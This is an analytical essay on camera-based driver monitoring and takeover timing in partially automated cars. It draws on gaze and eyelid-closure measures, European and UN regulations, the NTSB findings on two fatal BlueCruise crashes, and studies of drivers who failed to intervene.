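Sunglasses or a hand on top of the wheel can hide the driver's eyes from the camera, and software that falls back on head angle will miss a driver who lowers only her eyes. In *Adaptive automation*, an experiment in which a simulated car took over when the driver was distracted, the eye tracker sometimes failed to detect the driver's eyes, more often with some people than with others. The researchers therefore measured only whether the driver was looking at a particular screen, and used intervals of 1.5 or 4.5 seconds to smooth over short gaps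 such as blinks. Longer intervals prevent false alarms but delay the response, and a car at 120 km/h travels 150 metres in 4.5 seconds.

### Eye closure and PERCLOS

PERCLOS, short for "percentage of eyelid closure", is the share of a time window in which the eyelids cover at least 80 per cent of the pupil. The window is often one minute, though some systems use longer ones. If the eyelids cover that much of the pupil for a total of 9 seconds in a one-minute window, PERCLOS is 15 per cent.

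Normal blinking adds little to PERCLOS. If a driver blinks fifteen times a minute and her eyes are more than 80 per cent closed for a tenth of a second each time, her PERCLOS is 2.5 per cent. It rises when she is sleepy because her eyelids droop and her blinks become slower.

In the best-known test of PERCLOS, in 1998, David Dinges and colleagues kept people awake for 42 hours and regularly measured how often they failed to respond promptly to a signal. Of the drowsiness measures they compared, PERCLOS followed these lapses most closely. This is good evidence that it detects sleepiness in people who need sleep, but much weaker evidence that it detects mind-wandering in a well-rested driver, whose eyes may stay wide open. Very sleepy people can also stop responding while their eyes are open.

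PERCLOS also responds slowly because it averages over a window. Suppose a system uses a one-minute window and sounds an alert at 15 per cent (a limit chosen for illustration). If a driver whose PERCLOS is 2.5 per cent suddenly falls asleep, her eyes have to stay closed for another 12.5 per cent of a minute, or 7.5 seconds, before the alert sounds. At 120 km/h, the car travels 250 metres in that time. A monitoring system therefore also needs to time each closure separately.

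### What European rules and tests measure

European rules deal with sleepiness and distraction separately:

| Rule or test | What the car has to detect |
|---|---|
| EU drowsiness rule (2021) | Sleepiness, from steering or other signs, with or without a camera |
| EU distraction rule (2023) | A look downwards lasting more than 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h, or 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h |
| UN Regulation 171 | A driver who has disengaged from the driving task while using partial automation |
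| Euro NCAP's 2023 protocol | A look away of 3 seconds or more, shorter looks adding up to 10 seconds in 30, phone use, and closed eyes |

The EU drowsiness rule does not require manufacturers to use PERCLOS. They can infer sleepiness from how the driver steers, and they validate their systems against drivers' ratings of their own sleepiness. The UN's forum on vehicle rules has adopted a drowsiness regulation based on the EU one, by 35 votes to none, according to *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation. The forum's March 2026 agenda also included a separate regulation on distraction, according to a notice on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

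UN Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to design partial automation to keep the driver engaged. The car may not begin a lane change or other manoeuvre if it detects that she has disengaged, or while it is warning her about it. If she ignores a series of escalating warnings, the car must bring itself to a safe stop.

A 2026 proposal would define visual disengagement more precisely. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a driver would count as visually engaged again only after returning their gaze for at least 200 milliseconds, and looking at the dashboard could count as engagement for at most 3 seconds. The proposal would also have systems assess changes in gaze direction.

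A 200-millisecond glance shows that a driver has moved her eyes back to the road, but it is far too short for her to take in the traffic. In a study by Lu and colleagues, people watching motorway clips needed about three seconds just to place the surrounding cars in the right lanes.

The camera matters more as the rules let drivers take their hands off the wheel for longer. GlobalAutoRegs reports that when the UN working party approved draft amendments to these rules, Norway's representative welcomed the changes to driver monitoring but had reservations about extending hands-off driving. He thought the extension could bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

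Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, tests whether driver monitoring detects several short looks away from the road as well as single long ones. Two fatal crashes in the United States show why such testing matters.

### The BlueCruise crashes

The Fords that hit stopped vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia in 2024 both had cameras monitoring their drivers. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that the monitoring did not effectively prevent either driver from disengaging from driving.

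In San Antonio, the driver repeatedly looked away from the road and glanced back only briefly. The NTSB concluded that the car's central screen had distracted him. Each glance at the road could reset the timer that triggers a distraction alert, so he could look away most of the time without setting off the alert.

For example, an alert might sound after five seconds of looking away, with any look at the road resetting the timer. (Ford's actual settings may differ.) A driver who repeatedly looks away for 4.5 seconds and back for 0.3 seconds would spend 94 per cent of her time looking away and never hear the alert. At the speed of the San Antonio car, nearly 75 mph, she would travel about 150 metres during each look away. If the alert instead sounded after a total of ten seconds of looking away in any 30, she would hear it after 10.6 seconds, during her third look away.

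Requiring the driver to look back for at least 200 milliseconds would not solve this problem, because a 300-millisecond look would still count. The car also has to measure how the driver's looks add up over time.

The driver in Philadelphia was probably using her phone. NTSB found that the monitoring system did not distinguish between looking at the road and looking at an object held in front of it, so she could have been distracted by her phone without receiving an alert. Investigators also examined how the system classified the gaze of a stand-in driver who held up a phone and looked at a series of points.

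Better monitoring might not have prevented either crash. In both cases, the car ahead swerved around a stopped vehicle moments before the Ford hit that vehicle, leaving the Ford's driver little time to respond. The NTSB also found that the Philadelphia driver was impaired and travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. But both drivers were doing something that a camera should be able to detect, so the crashes show weaknesses in how Ford used the measurement as well as in the drivers' supervision.

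According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, the NTSB wants partial automation systems to warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up over a long period, and to detect whether drivers are looking at the road or at a phone in front of it. David Shepardson reports that Ford promised to consider the recommendations seriously, and that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, has three investigations into BlueCruise pending.

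### From open eyes to a prediction

Even a system that made none of these errors would measure only the start of what a supervisor needs to do. Suppose a driver is travelling at 28 metres per second, about 63 mph, when a stopped van comes into view 60 metres ahead:

| Step | What has to be true | Can a camera in the car show it? |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes open | Her eyelids are not covering her pupils | Yes |
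| Looking | Her gaze points towards the van | Approximately |
| Noticing | She is aware that something is there | No |
| Locating | She knows that it is in her lane, about 60 metres away | No |
| Understanding | She realises that it has stopped and that her car may not brake | No |
| Predicting | She expects to hit it in about two seconds | No |

Noticing and locating the van are part of perception, the first of Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, so the camera does not fully confirm even that level. It measures where her eyes point, and what she knows about the scene has to be inferred from that.

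Gaze monitoring is often more informative when it shows that a driver has not looked somewhere than when it shows that she has. If she has not checked her mirrors for 30 seconds, her knowledge of the traffic behind her is probably out of date, whereas if she has checked them, she may still not have registered what was there. Not looking does not prove that she is unaware of something, though, because people can see objects at the edge of their vision.

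#### Two cars on one line of sight

Suppose a driver can see one car 20 metres ahead and, through its windows, another 60 metres ahead. Both cars are in the same line of sight, so her gaze direction is the same whichever one she is looking at.

Her eyes do turn inwards slightly more to look at the nearer car. If her pupils are 63 millimetres apart, we can calculate the angle between the two eyes' lines of sight:

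```
angle ≈ distance between the pupils / distance to the car

car at 20 m     0.063 / 20 = 0.00315 radians = 0.18°
car at 60 m     0.063 / 60 = 0.00105 radians = 0.06°

-----
difference                                     0.12°
```

If the system's estimate of gaze direction can be wrong by 3 degrees, the possible error is 25 times this difference. An error of 3 degrees also makes it hard to tell which of two side-by-side objects a driver is looking at. At 50 metres, it shifts the estimated point of gaze by 2.6 metres (50 × tan 3°), most of the width of a lane. At 100 metres the shift is 5.2 metres, so a driver who seems to be looking at a car in her own lane may be looking at one in the next.

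Convergence would be more useful for detecting a phone. When a driver looks at a phone 60 centimetres away, the lines of sight from her two eyes meet at about 6 degrees, compared with almost zero when she looks at the road. A system that tracked each eye accurately could in principle use this difference to catch someone reading a phone in front of the windscreen, but software could probably find the phone in the camera image more easily.

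#### Perfect gaze data

A more accurate eye tracker would reduce the error in gaze direction, and the car's radar could measure how far away each object was. Together, they might show which car the driver was looking at, but they would not show how far away she thought it was, how fast she thought it was moving or where she expected it to go.

Two drivers can look at the same car 60 metres ahead for the same length of time, but one assumes it is keeping up with the traffic while the other realises it has stopped. The eye tracker records identical data for both, although only the second driver knows she has about two seconds to avoid a collision. Radar correctly measures the speed of the car ahead, but it doesn't show whether either driver has judged that speed correctly.

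How a driver's gaze moves over time may not reveal what she understands, because the same movement can have different explanations. *Drivers use active gaze to monitor waypoints during automated driving* discusses the finding that drivers look further along the road when they are not steering. They might do this because they are anticipating what will happen, but the researchers suggest they are compensating for finding the car's path harder to predict when they are not steering it. If so, looking further ahead does not indicate better awareness.

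### Drivers who crashed while looking

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, provide the strongest evidence that looking is not enough. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, 76 of whom took part in the two experiments that Pipkorn later analysed. In those two, 21 drivers crashed into an object in their lane while looking at it. (This is the result that Pipkorn rounds up to a third of the drivers. The exact figure is 28 per cent.)

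In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), 76 drivers supervised a Volvo that seemed to drive itself, while a safety driver in the back seat actually controlled it. The car followed another at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes. Beforehand, the researchers told the drivers that the system had limits, gave examples such as objects in the lane, and instructed them to supervise it throughout and intervene when necessary.

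A researcher in the back seat watched each driver on video and triggered reminders when the driver looked away for too long or too often, a job that a camera and software would do in a production car. Thirty of the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel and got a reminder if they let go for more than five seconds.

After half an hour, the Volvo came over a crest and the driver could see either an inflatable car or a rubbish bag in the lane, about 11 seconds before reaching it. The car ahead then hid the object. With about three seconds left, that car swerved and revealed the object 60 metres away. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning.

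| Group | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|
| Had to keep hands on the wheel | 9 of 30 |
| Could take hands off the wheel | 12 of 46 |
| Inflatable car in the lane | 8 of 30 |
| Rubbish bag in the lane | 13 of 46 |
| Reported high trust that the car would cope | 21 of 46 |
| Reported low trust that the car would cope | 0 of 26 |

The four drivers who reported medium trust all avoided the object. All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the final two seconds, so a gaze alert then could have flagged at most one driver. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel but did not get all of them to intervene.

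#### Expecting the car to act

Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to expectation mismatch, where the driver expects the automation to do something it does not do. Gustavsson and colleagues had earlier found that 95 per cent of the drivers who crashed reported such an expectation.

The follow-up by Pipkorn and colleagues shows where trusting and distrustful drivers began to differ:

| Median time before reaching the object | High trust | Low trust |
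|---|---|---|
| Driver looks surprised | 7.57 s | 7.34 s |
| Hands on the wheel (drivers who began with them off) | 1.23 s | 2.40 s |
| Driver begins to steer | 1.10 s | 1.91 s |

Both groups noticed that something was wrong at about the same time, but the drivers with high trust typically began to steer 0.8 seconds later. At 70 km/h, the car covers about 16 metres in that time.

Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to brake tolerate more looming (growth of the object's image) before they act. Judging by the times to collision, the image was growing by about 52 per cent per second when the median driver with low trust began to steer, and by about 91 per cent per second when the median driver with high trust did. This difference fits the explanation but does not prove it, because a driver who starts later for any reason will face more looming.

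Trust cannot be the whole explanation either, because 25 of the drivers with high trust avoided the object. They tended to look surprised sooner than the drivers who crashed, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Drivers also rated their trust after the event, so the outcome could have influenced their answers.

On a real road, drivers would be among other vehicles and would have no researcher in the back seat. Some participants may have assumed that the experimenters would not let them crash, which would have encouraged them to wait. The exact crash rate may therefore not apply to ordinary driving. But the experiment shows that drivers can watch the road and still fail to intervene in time, even after training and reminders.

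A simulator experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers supervising partial automation responded to hazards significantly later than manual drivers and had less time left before a collision. The researchers also found one difference in how soon drivers first looked at a pedestrian, but suspect it occurred by chance.

#### Looking without noticing

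Most of the test-track drivers who crashed had reacted visibly to the object. People can also look straight at something without noticing it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people counted the passes in a basketball video, and about half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking among the players. When Daniel Memmert repeated the experiment with an eye tracker in 2006, people who missed the gorilla had looked at it for about as long as those who noticed it, roughly one second on average.

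A driver who is deep in thought could miss a stopped van in the same way. A camera would record her eyes on the road, as it would for a driver who had seen the van and was waiting for the car to brake. A warning that points out the van may be enough for the driver who missed it, but the one who saw it needs to know that the car is not going to stop.

Victor and colleagues conclude that manufacturers should either design automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakably clear that the driver has to lead. The second option is difficult, since some drivers still crashed after their classroom training had explained the system's limits in detail.

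### The case for monitoring

Gaze monitoring is useful because a camera can directly detect when a driver isn't looking at the road, and a driver who isn't looking usually can't respond to a hazard in time. The operator in the Tempe crash looked down about six seconds before the impact. An alert after 3.5 seconds of looking down would have given her about 2.5 seconds' warning, and alerts earlier in the trip might have done more to prevent the crash.

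Drivers also respond to such alerts, as they did in the 14-month evaluation of a pre-production system. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, from the UK's professional body for ergonomics (CIEHF), noted in its discussion of a fatal Tesla crash in 2018 that nobody had published evidence that steering-wheel sensors or head and eye tracking kept drivers detecting hazards in ordinary driving. Drivers' responses to alerts only partly answer that criticism.

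The Tesla measured attention by the force on its steering wheel, and its driver had been using a game app on a phone before the crash. Drivers can satisfy this kind of sensor by nudging the wheel, but it is harder for them to satisfy a camera without looking up. CIEHF urges regulators to set minimum standards for monitoring.

#### Gaze as a statistical clue

Gaze can also help predict who will respond badly, though it doesn't show what an individual driver knows. Tivesten and colleagues examined where the test-track drivers had looked during the half-hour before they met the object. Three patterns were associated with crashing: looking at the road less, responding slowly to reminders, and keeping their gaze unusually concentrated on the centre of the road. About 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed showed the first pattern.

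The third pattern matters for the design of alerts. A driver who stares straight ahead would score well on a simple measure of eyes on the road, but in this experiment such staring went with a higher risk of crashing. A long record of how a driver divides her attention seems more informative than her gaze at any one moment.

Other research links gaze to awareness more directly. *Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* (2021) trained a machine-learning model on the eye movements of people who watched driving videos and then recreated the traffic they had seen, much as Lu and colleagues' participants did. The model's predicted awareness scores correlated with the measured scores at about 0.72, so they accounted for about half of the variation (0.72² ≈ 0.52).

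This correlation is strong for such an indirect measure, but part of it may reflect viewing time. The videos lasted from 1 to 20 seconds, and people who watch for longer look at more places and remember more. The score also combined errors in the cars' positions, distances and speeds, so a driver could score well and still misjudge the one car she was about to steer into.

### Predicting readiness from several signals

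Many researchers now combine gaze with other signals to estimate whether a driver is ready to take over. *Driver-Net* (Rezaei and Azarmi, 2025) used three cameras to record the head, hands and posture of drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. Its model classified readiness with up to 95.8 per cent accuracy.

It makes sense to add posture and hand position, because a driver holding a phone takes longer to reach the wheel. They help predict how soon she can act, but reveal no more than gaze does about where she thinks the other cars are. The result comes from a single simulator, so it doesn't show how accurate the model would be in a different cabin, under different lighting or on a real road.

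Even that accuracy could produce many false alarms. Suppose drivers are unready in 50 of every 1,000 checks, and the model is right 95.8 per cent of the time for both ready and unready drivers. It would flag about 48 of the 50 unready drivers, but also about 40 of the 950 ready ones. Nearly half of its alerts would be false, and drivers who receive many false alerts may start to ignore them.

#### Does the driver's state predict the takeover?

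In *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) measured several signals from 38 drivers in a simulator, including heart rate, skin conductance (which rises with arousal) and blood oxygen at the front of the brain. Each driver took over six times. In half of the takeovers, a pedestrian had stepped into the road, and in the other half, a crashed or stopped vehicle blocked a lane. Before each takeover, drivers had no other task, held a conversation or did a spoken memory task.

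The type of hazard affected how long drivers took to clear it far more than the task did. Drivers with no other task cleared the pedestrian about 15 seconds after their first input and the vehicle after about 8.6 seconds. Neither the conversation nor the memory task changed these times significantly.

These figures measure how long a manoeuvre lasted, not how long drivers took to begin it, and stopping for a pedestrian may take longer than changing lanes around a vehicle. The pedestrian also always appeared earlier in the session than the vehicle, so practice may have contributed to the difference. The researchers acknowledge this and note that the two hazards also differed in urgency, predictability and movement.

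Surprisingly, drivers showed fewer bursts of skin conductance during the memory task than when they had nothing else to do, and they rated the memory task as less mentally demanding. Azimi and colleagues suggest that passive watching may itself be demanding, or that drivers neglected the extra tasks to watch the road. Either way, a system that took low arousal to mean low workload could misjudge what these drivers were doing.

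The researchers argue that cars should combine several kinds of sensor, because a driver can perform normally while her internal state changes. That argument is incomplete, since a change that doesn't affect her driving may not matter for safety. Their study compared groups of takeovers and did not test whether the signals could predict how well a particular driver takes over. It does suggest that no readiness score based only on the driver can be reliable for every hazard. A driver may be ready to steer around a stopped vehicle but not to deal with a pedestrian whose next move she can't predict.

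#### Using the camera to decide when the car should help

Some researchers would let the person drive and have the automation step in when gaze monitoring shows she has looked away, instead of asking her to supervise the automation. De Winter and others at Delft University of Technology studied versions of this idea with 91 people in a simulator. They argue that people are probably unsuited to supervising today's driving automation, and that drivers are less likely to rely on the backup if they don't know when it is active.

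This approach makes better use of what the camera can measure. To provide backup, the car only needs to detect that the driver has looked away, which an eye tracker can do. It doesn't have to establish that she has understood the traffic before relying on her to take over. The approach would still need automation good enough to drive safely each time she looks away, and it gives up much of the convenience people want when they buy partial automation.

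## Setting the time allowed for a takeover

A time budget has to be long enough for the car to detect the problem and alert the driver, and for the driver to make a first response, learn enough about the traffic to choose an action, and carry it out. At 110 km/h, the car travels 30.6 metres every second.

| What the driver has time to do | Time | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First steer or brake (average across experiments) | 2.7 s | 83 m |
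| Spot a hidden hazard about as well as a manual driver | 8 s | 244 m |
| Judge small speed differences between surrounding cars | 20 s | 611 m |

These times overlap, because a driver can look around while she reaches for the wheel, but the manoeuvre takes additional time. Suppose the car detects a blocked lane in half a second, and the driver brakes at 4 metres per second squared, which is firm but short of an emergency stop. Braking to a stop from 30.6 metres per second then takes another 117 metres (30.6² / (2 × 4)).

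```
                      first        hidden       small speed
                      response     hazard       differences
detection (0.5 s)      15 m         15 m          15 m
driver                 83 m        244 m         611 m
braking               117 m        117 m         117 m
                      -----        -----         -----
distance needed       215 m        376 m         743 m
time at 110 km/h      7.0 s       12.3 s        24.3 s
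```

Researchers commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds to take over, according to Liang and colleagues. In this example, that is enough time for an average first response and firm braking, but it leaves no time to understand the traffic.

The last column is a reasonable target for a planned handover, after which the driver has to merge or change lanes, but she doesn't need that long to avoid a blocked lane. Her steering may take up to 40 seconds to settle fully, and at this speed the car travels 1.2 kilometres in that time.

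### Emergencies a driver can't take over

By the same calculation, a car travelling at 110 km/h can't rely on an out-of-the-loop driver to avoid a stopped vehicle that comes into view less than about 215 metres ahead, because the average driver would have too little room to respond and stop with firm braking. In the Volvo test-track experiments, the object appeared 60 metres ahead. A car at 110 km/h would reach it in two seconds, before the average driver had touched the controls. Even if the car braked instantly, it would need to slow at 7.8 metres per second squared to stop in time.

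| Event | Notice the car can give | Who can handle it |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway exit or mapped roadworks | Minutes | The driver |
| Fading lane markings or worsening rain | Seconds to minutes | The driver, if the car can keep driving safely until she is ready |
| Hard braking ahead, a car cutting in, a pedestrian stepping out | Often under three seconds | The car |
| Sudden steering or sensor failure | None | The car, with whatever still works |

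UN Regulation 157 divides the work in much the same way. It covers automated lane keeping, a form of conditional automation for roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. The UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) administers the regulation, which took effect in January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). The first version covered speeds up to 60 km/h, and the amended version allows up to 130 km/h.

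Under the regulation, a car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or blocked lane from any speed at which the system operates. When a collision is imminent, the system must brake as hard as necessary, or swerve if appropriate, and must not switch itself off just because the situation is difficult.

The rule for vehicles that cut in shows how little time the car may have. If the other vehicle is slower by *v* metres per second, the automated car must avoid it whenever the time to collision exceeds:

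```
v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds
```

The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 metres per second squared just prevents contact. The second allows 0.35 seconds for a delay before full braking. For a vehicle travelling 36 km/h (10 metres per second) slower, the limit is 1.2 seconds. A person already driving takes about that long just to respond. (The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand.)

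### The ten-second transition in Regulation 157

For problems that the driver can handle, the regulation sets out a sequence:

1. At the start, the car shows a visual request and adds a sound or vibration. Films and other entertainment on its built-in screens stop.
2. Within four seconds, the warning becomes stronger and includes vibration, unless the car is stationary.
3. If the driver hasn't taken over, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request.

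The car must give the driver at least ten seconds to take over before it begins to stop. The UK Department for Transport describes this as a requirement to take over within ten seconds. The car keeps driving itself throughout, and the driver can still take over while it is stopping. The ten seconds are therefore quite different from an experimental time budget that ends in a crash.

If a problem is known in advance, the car must alert the driver early enough that it can stop before reaching the problem even if nobody responds. At 110 km/h, a car that travels for ten seconds after the alert and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 422 metres to stop. This takes 17.6 seconds, and the driver could take over at any point during that time. If the problem is unexpected, the car only has to alert the driver as soon as it detects the problem, so the warning distance depends on its sensors.

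Some drivers in the Department for Transport's experiment took longer than ten seconds to take over, and the researchers question whether that is enough time. They note that even putting the lid on a pen can delay a takeover. But the drivers were given 30 seconds and didn't know about the ten-second rule, so the experiment probably overstates how many drivers would miss the deadline.

A bigger concern is that drivers can take over too soon. The car can hand over control as soon as it detects a driver's hands on the wheel and one sign of attention, such as looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors. A driver can meet both conditions within two seconds. The ten-second period gives her a chance to understand the traffic, but she doesn't have to use it.

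### Adding a buffer to the predicted time

Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed period suits every driver and situation. They propose an adaptive time budget:

```
time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer
```

The car would predict how long a particular driver needs to make her first deliberate input, from signals such as her hand position, her gaze and the surrounding traffic. It would then add a buffer to allow for errors in the prediction and give her time for the manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues rate the evidence for traffic conditions and physical readiness as strong, and the evidence for gaze and mental state as still emerging. The car can therefore probably predict when she will be able to act better than it can predict when she will understand the situation.

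Researchers estimated a suitable buffer by subtracting the takeover times from the time budgets that ten studies recommended. The buffers averaged 6.00 seconds and the takeover times 2.65 seconds, so the researchers suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

The 6-second average partly reflects which time budgets the experimenters chose to test. Two of the ten studies tested only one budget, and six recommended the longest one they had tested. The individual buffers ranged from about 4 to 12 seconds.

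Adding a fixed buffer to the average takeover time can also leave slow drivers with too little time. In the heavy-traffic experiment, drivers took 3.52 seconds on average, so a 6-second buffer would allow 9.5 seconds in total. If one driver in a hundred needs 7.1 seconds, as the earlier log-normal calculation suggests, that driver has 2.4 seconds left. At 110 km/h, she is then 74 metres from the obstacle and has to brake at about 6.3 metres per second squared to stop in time. It would be safer to base the time allowed on how long a slow driver might take than on the average.

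The car can give the driver more time only if it detects the problem early enough. If its sensors can identify an obstacle 200 metres away, it can give 6.5 seconds' notice at 110 km/h and 12 seconds at 60 km/h. When it predicts that the driver will be slow to take over, it may have to reduce speed before any problem arises.

#### Can a warning come too early?

Liang and colleagues also propose an inverted-U relationship between the time budget and the outcome of the takeover. The outcome improves as drivers get more time, peaks, and then gradually worsens. The proposal is qualitative, and they recommend simulator experiments to test it.

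Their curve measures a combination of safety, comfort and efficiency. They expect safety to stay high past the peak, while the wait becomes inefficient and annoying. So even if the curve is right, a long warning wouldn't necessarily cause more crashes.

There is good evidence for the rising half of the curve, because very short budgets clearly lead to worse takeovers. The falling half has much less support:

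- Wan and Wu (2018) tested budgets from 3 to 60 seconds and considered 10 acceptable for a safe and efficient takeover. Safety improved little with longer budgets, which suggests a plateau.
- Huang and Pitts (2022) warned that drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm, but they tested only 4 and 7 seconds.
- Yin and Pan (2020) found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15, which suggests that any peak comes late for some drivers.

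*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025) can't settle the question either. Its 57 drivers made 466 usable takeovers in a simulator, always with seven seconds available, and said how many seconds they would add or remove. It found that better situation awareness went with faster responses, while spare capacity (a driver's ability minus the demands of the task) mattered more for the quality of the takeover. This supports setting the buffer by the difficulty of the situation as well as the driver's likely response time.

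*Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, by Pampel, Large and colleagues, provides the most direct comparison of a short and a very long warning. Sixteen drivers sat in a simulated car that followed a motorway traffic jam at 40 mph. On some trips, they played Tetris on a tablet. When the jam cleared, the car returned control after either 5 or 50 seconds' notice.

Drivers averaged 63.9 mph in their first minute of manual driving after the long warning and 60.7 mph after the short one. The researchers take the higher speed as a sign that drivers had adapted better to the clear road, though speed is an indirect measure of awareness. The difference had shrunk by the end of the minute. Overall lane keeping and visual search did not differ significantly.

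The 50-second warning therefore did no obvious harm, but 16 drivers are too few to rule out a small effect. The drivers also couldn't take over early. In a real car, a driver with 50 seconds' notice might take the wheel after two seconds, or go back to her game and forget the warning.

### Helping people before and during a takeover

Besides giving longer warnings, designers can try to keep people more involved while the automation is working, or help them understand the scene faster when they need to take over.

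#### Staged warnings and roadside signs

A staged warning first alerts the driver that a takeover is coming, then signals her to act. Pampel and colleagues cite research by van der Heiden and colleagues (2017) in which warnings 20 seconds before the handover helped drivers understand the situation more fully. Staged warnings only work for problems the car can predict, and drivers may learn to ignore early warnings if many are unnecessary. Like any takeover request, each stage should include sound or vibration as well as a message on the screen.

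A study for the US Federal Highway Administration supports combining alerts in the car with electronic roadside signs. Drivers who saw a sign that gave information tended to change lanes sooner after passing it than drivers who saw one that gave an instruction. Knowing the reason for a lane change may help drivers plan it, but the timing of their lane changes doesn't show what they understood.

#### Displays that point out hazards

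Lorenz, Kerschbaum and Schumann (2014) tested two displays that projected guidance onto the simulated road, one marking the area to avoid in red and the other a safe path in green. Neither made the 46 participants take over faster, but the displays affected whether they braked or steered and how well they did it.

A display can also mislead. A green path is dangerous if the software has missed a motorcycle in the next lane, and the amber border for fleet supervisors discouraged some interventions that the researchers wanted. When the software may be wrong, marking a hazard seems safer than marking a path, although it gives the driver less help in deciding what to do.

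#### Shared control

Keeping hands on the wheel didn't prevent crashes on the test track, but those drivers weren't steering. With shared control, the driver steers continuously while the car applies force to the same wheel.

Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) gave 32 people different kinds of steering guidance in a simulator and then switched it off without warning. Continuous guidance kept drivers closest to the centre of the lane, but their steering was briefly affected when the guidance stopped. Guidance that acted only when they strayed more than half a metre from the centre had no such after-effect. Drivers can apparently come to depend on guidance even while they are steering, and leaving routine corrections to them seems to prevent this.

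Regulation 157 allows a related method, in which the car gradually reduces its steering support after a takeover to get the driver used to steering again. This could help with unsteady lane keeping, but it doesn't show the driver what is in the next lane.

#### Active tasks, rotation and breaks

Another option is to return part of the work to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people perform a flight-simulation task while automation monitored the engines. Some people took over the monitoring for ten minutes midway through the experiment. When the automation resumed, this group detected more of its failures than people who had never taken over.

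This is encouraging because the benefit continued after the manual period. The equivalent for drivers would be regular stretches of manual driving on easy roads. But drivers would have to take over again for each stretch, and they may resent this if they bought the car to avoid driving.

An unrelated task may keep people alert without making them aware of the situation. Pampel and colleagues found that drivers who had not been playing a game were less steady in their lane at first than those who had, and took up to 25 seconds to settle after the short warning. The game may have kept its players more alert, or the other drivers may have been turning the wheel to try to take over early.

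Breaks help people stay vigilant. In Mackworth's research, observers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the usual decline. A control room can rotate staff this way, but each new supervisor needs time to learn what every vehicle is doing, so overlapping their shifts by a few minutes would help. A driver alone in a car has nobody to replace her, so she has to stop or drive manually to get a break from supervising.

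#### Takeover practice

*Training to Improve Drivers' Behavior When Partial Driving Automation Fails* (Roberts and Ebadi, 2022) compared a computer-based training programme with a user manual and a placebo programme. Drivers who had done the training had better situation awareness and took back control more effectively when partial automation reached its limits.

The awareness data come from SART, a questionnaire on which people rate their own awareness. Training might make people more confident as well as more aware, so the improvement in their takeovers is stronger evidence of a benefit. It is unclear how long that benefit lasts. Russell and colleagues' training changed how drivers supervised the car but not how fast they responded to a surprise, so practising the takeover itself may matter more than learning about the system.

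### Checking what the person has understood

None of these remedies confirms that a particular driver has understood the scene. A car could check this by asking her. The times below are rough estimates, and no published road trial appears to have tested any such check as a condition for returning control to a driver.

| Check | What a correct answer would show | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Say "ready to drive" | She believes she is ready | 1 s |
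| Answer a question, such as "Is there a car on your left?" | She knows about that car | 3 s |
| Name or point to the hazard | She has noticed it, but may have misjudged its speed | 2–3 s |
| Choose to brake, go left or go right | She has picked a workable action | 2–3 s, plus time to decide |

The first check has at least been tested in a simulator at Loughborough, where it may have prompted drivers to put their phones away first. Researchers also use real-time questions, though these seem less sensitive than SAGAT.

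Asking a driver to choose a path comes closest to testing what she needs to know. But with three options, a driver who has understood nothing has a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. A second question with three options would reduce that chance to one in nine, but it would take another two or three seconds, and a car at 110 km/h travels 92 metres in three seconds. Choosing a path also directs her attention to one part of the scene, perhaps away from the car she most needs to see.

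A more basic difficulty is that the car has to have the right answer. If it is handing over because it can't interpret the road ahead, it can't check whether the driver has interpreted the road correctly. It may still have other relevant information, such as whether the left lane is free, and could ask about that.

Comprehension checks therefore look most useful when there is plenty of time and the car can keep driving or stay still, such as before a motorway exit. They would also suit remote operators, who could identify what is blocking a stationary vehicle before taking control. Remote assistants in commercial service already choose paths, but they do so as part of their job rather than as a comprehension check, and companies have not published how often they choose wrongly.

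### When nobody responds

A driver may be asleep, ill or unwilling to respond, so the car needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the driver. Under Regulation 157, this fallback is a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a standstill with its hazard lights on, usually braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting ten seconds.

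The regulation requires the car to find at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate movement, within the last 30 seconds. If it can't, it warns her, and after at most 15 seconds it issues a takeover request. If she falls asleep just after showing both signs, the car could drive for 55 seconds before starting to stop. At 110 km/h, it would travel about 1.8 kilometres from when she fell asleep to when it stopped. This delay is acceptable only because the car must handle any emergency on the way.

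#### Where stopping is dangerous

The car has to stop in the safest place it can reach, such as a hard shoulder or an emergency refuge. If it can't change lanes, it stops in its own lane. Regulation 157 therefore allows speeds above 60 km/h only for systems that can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

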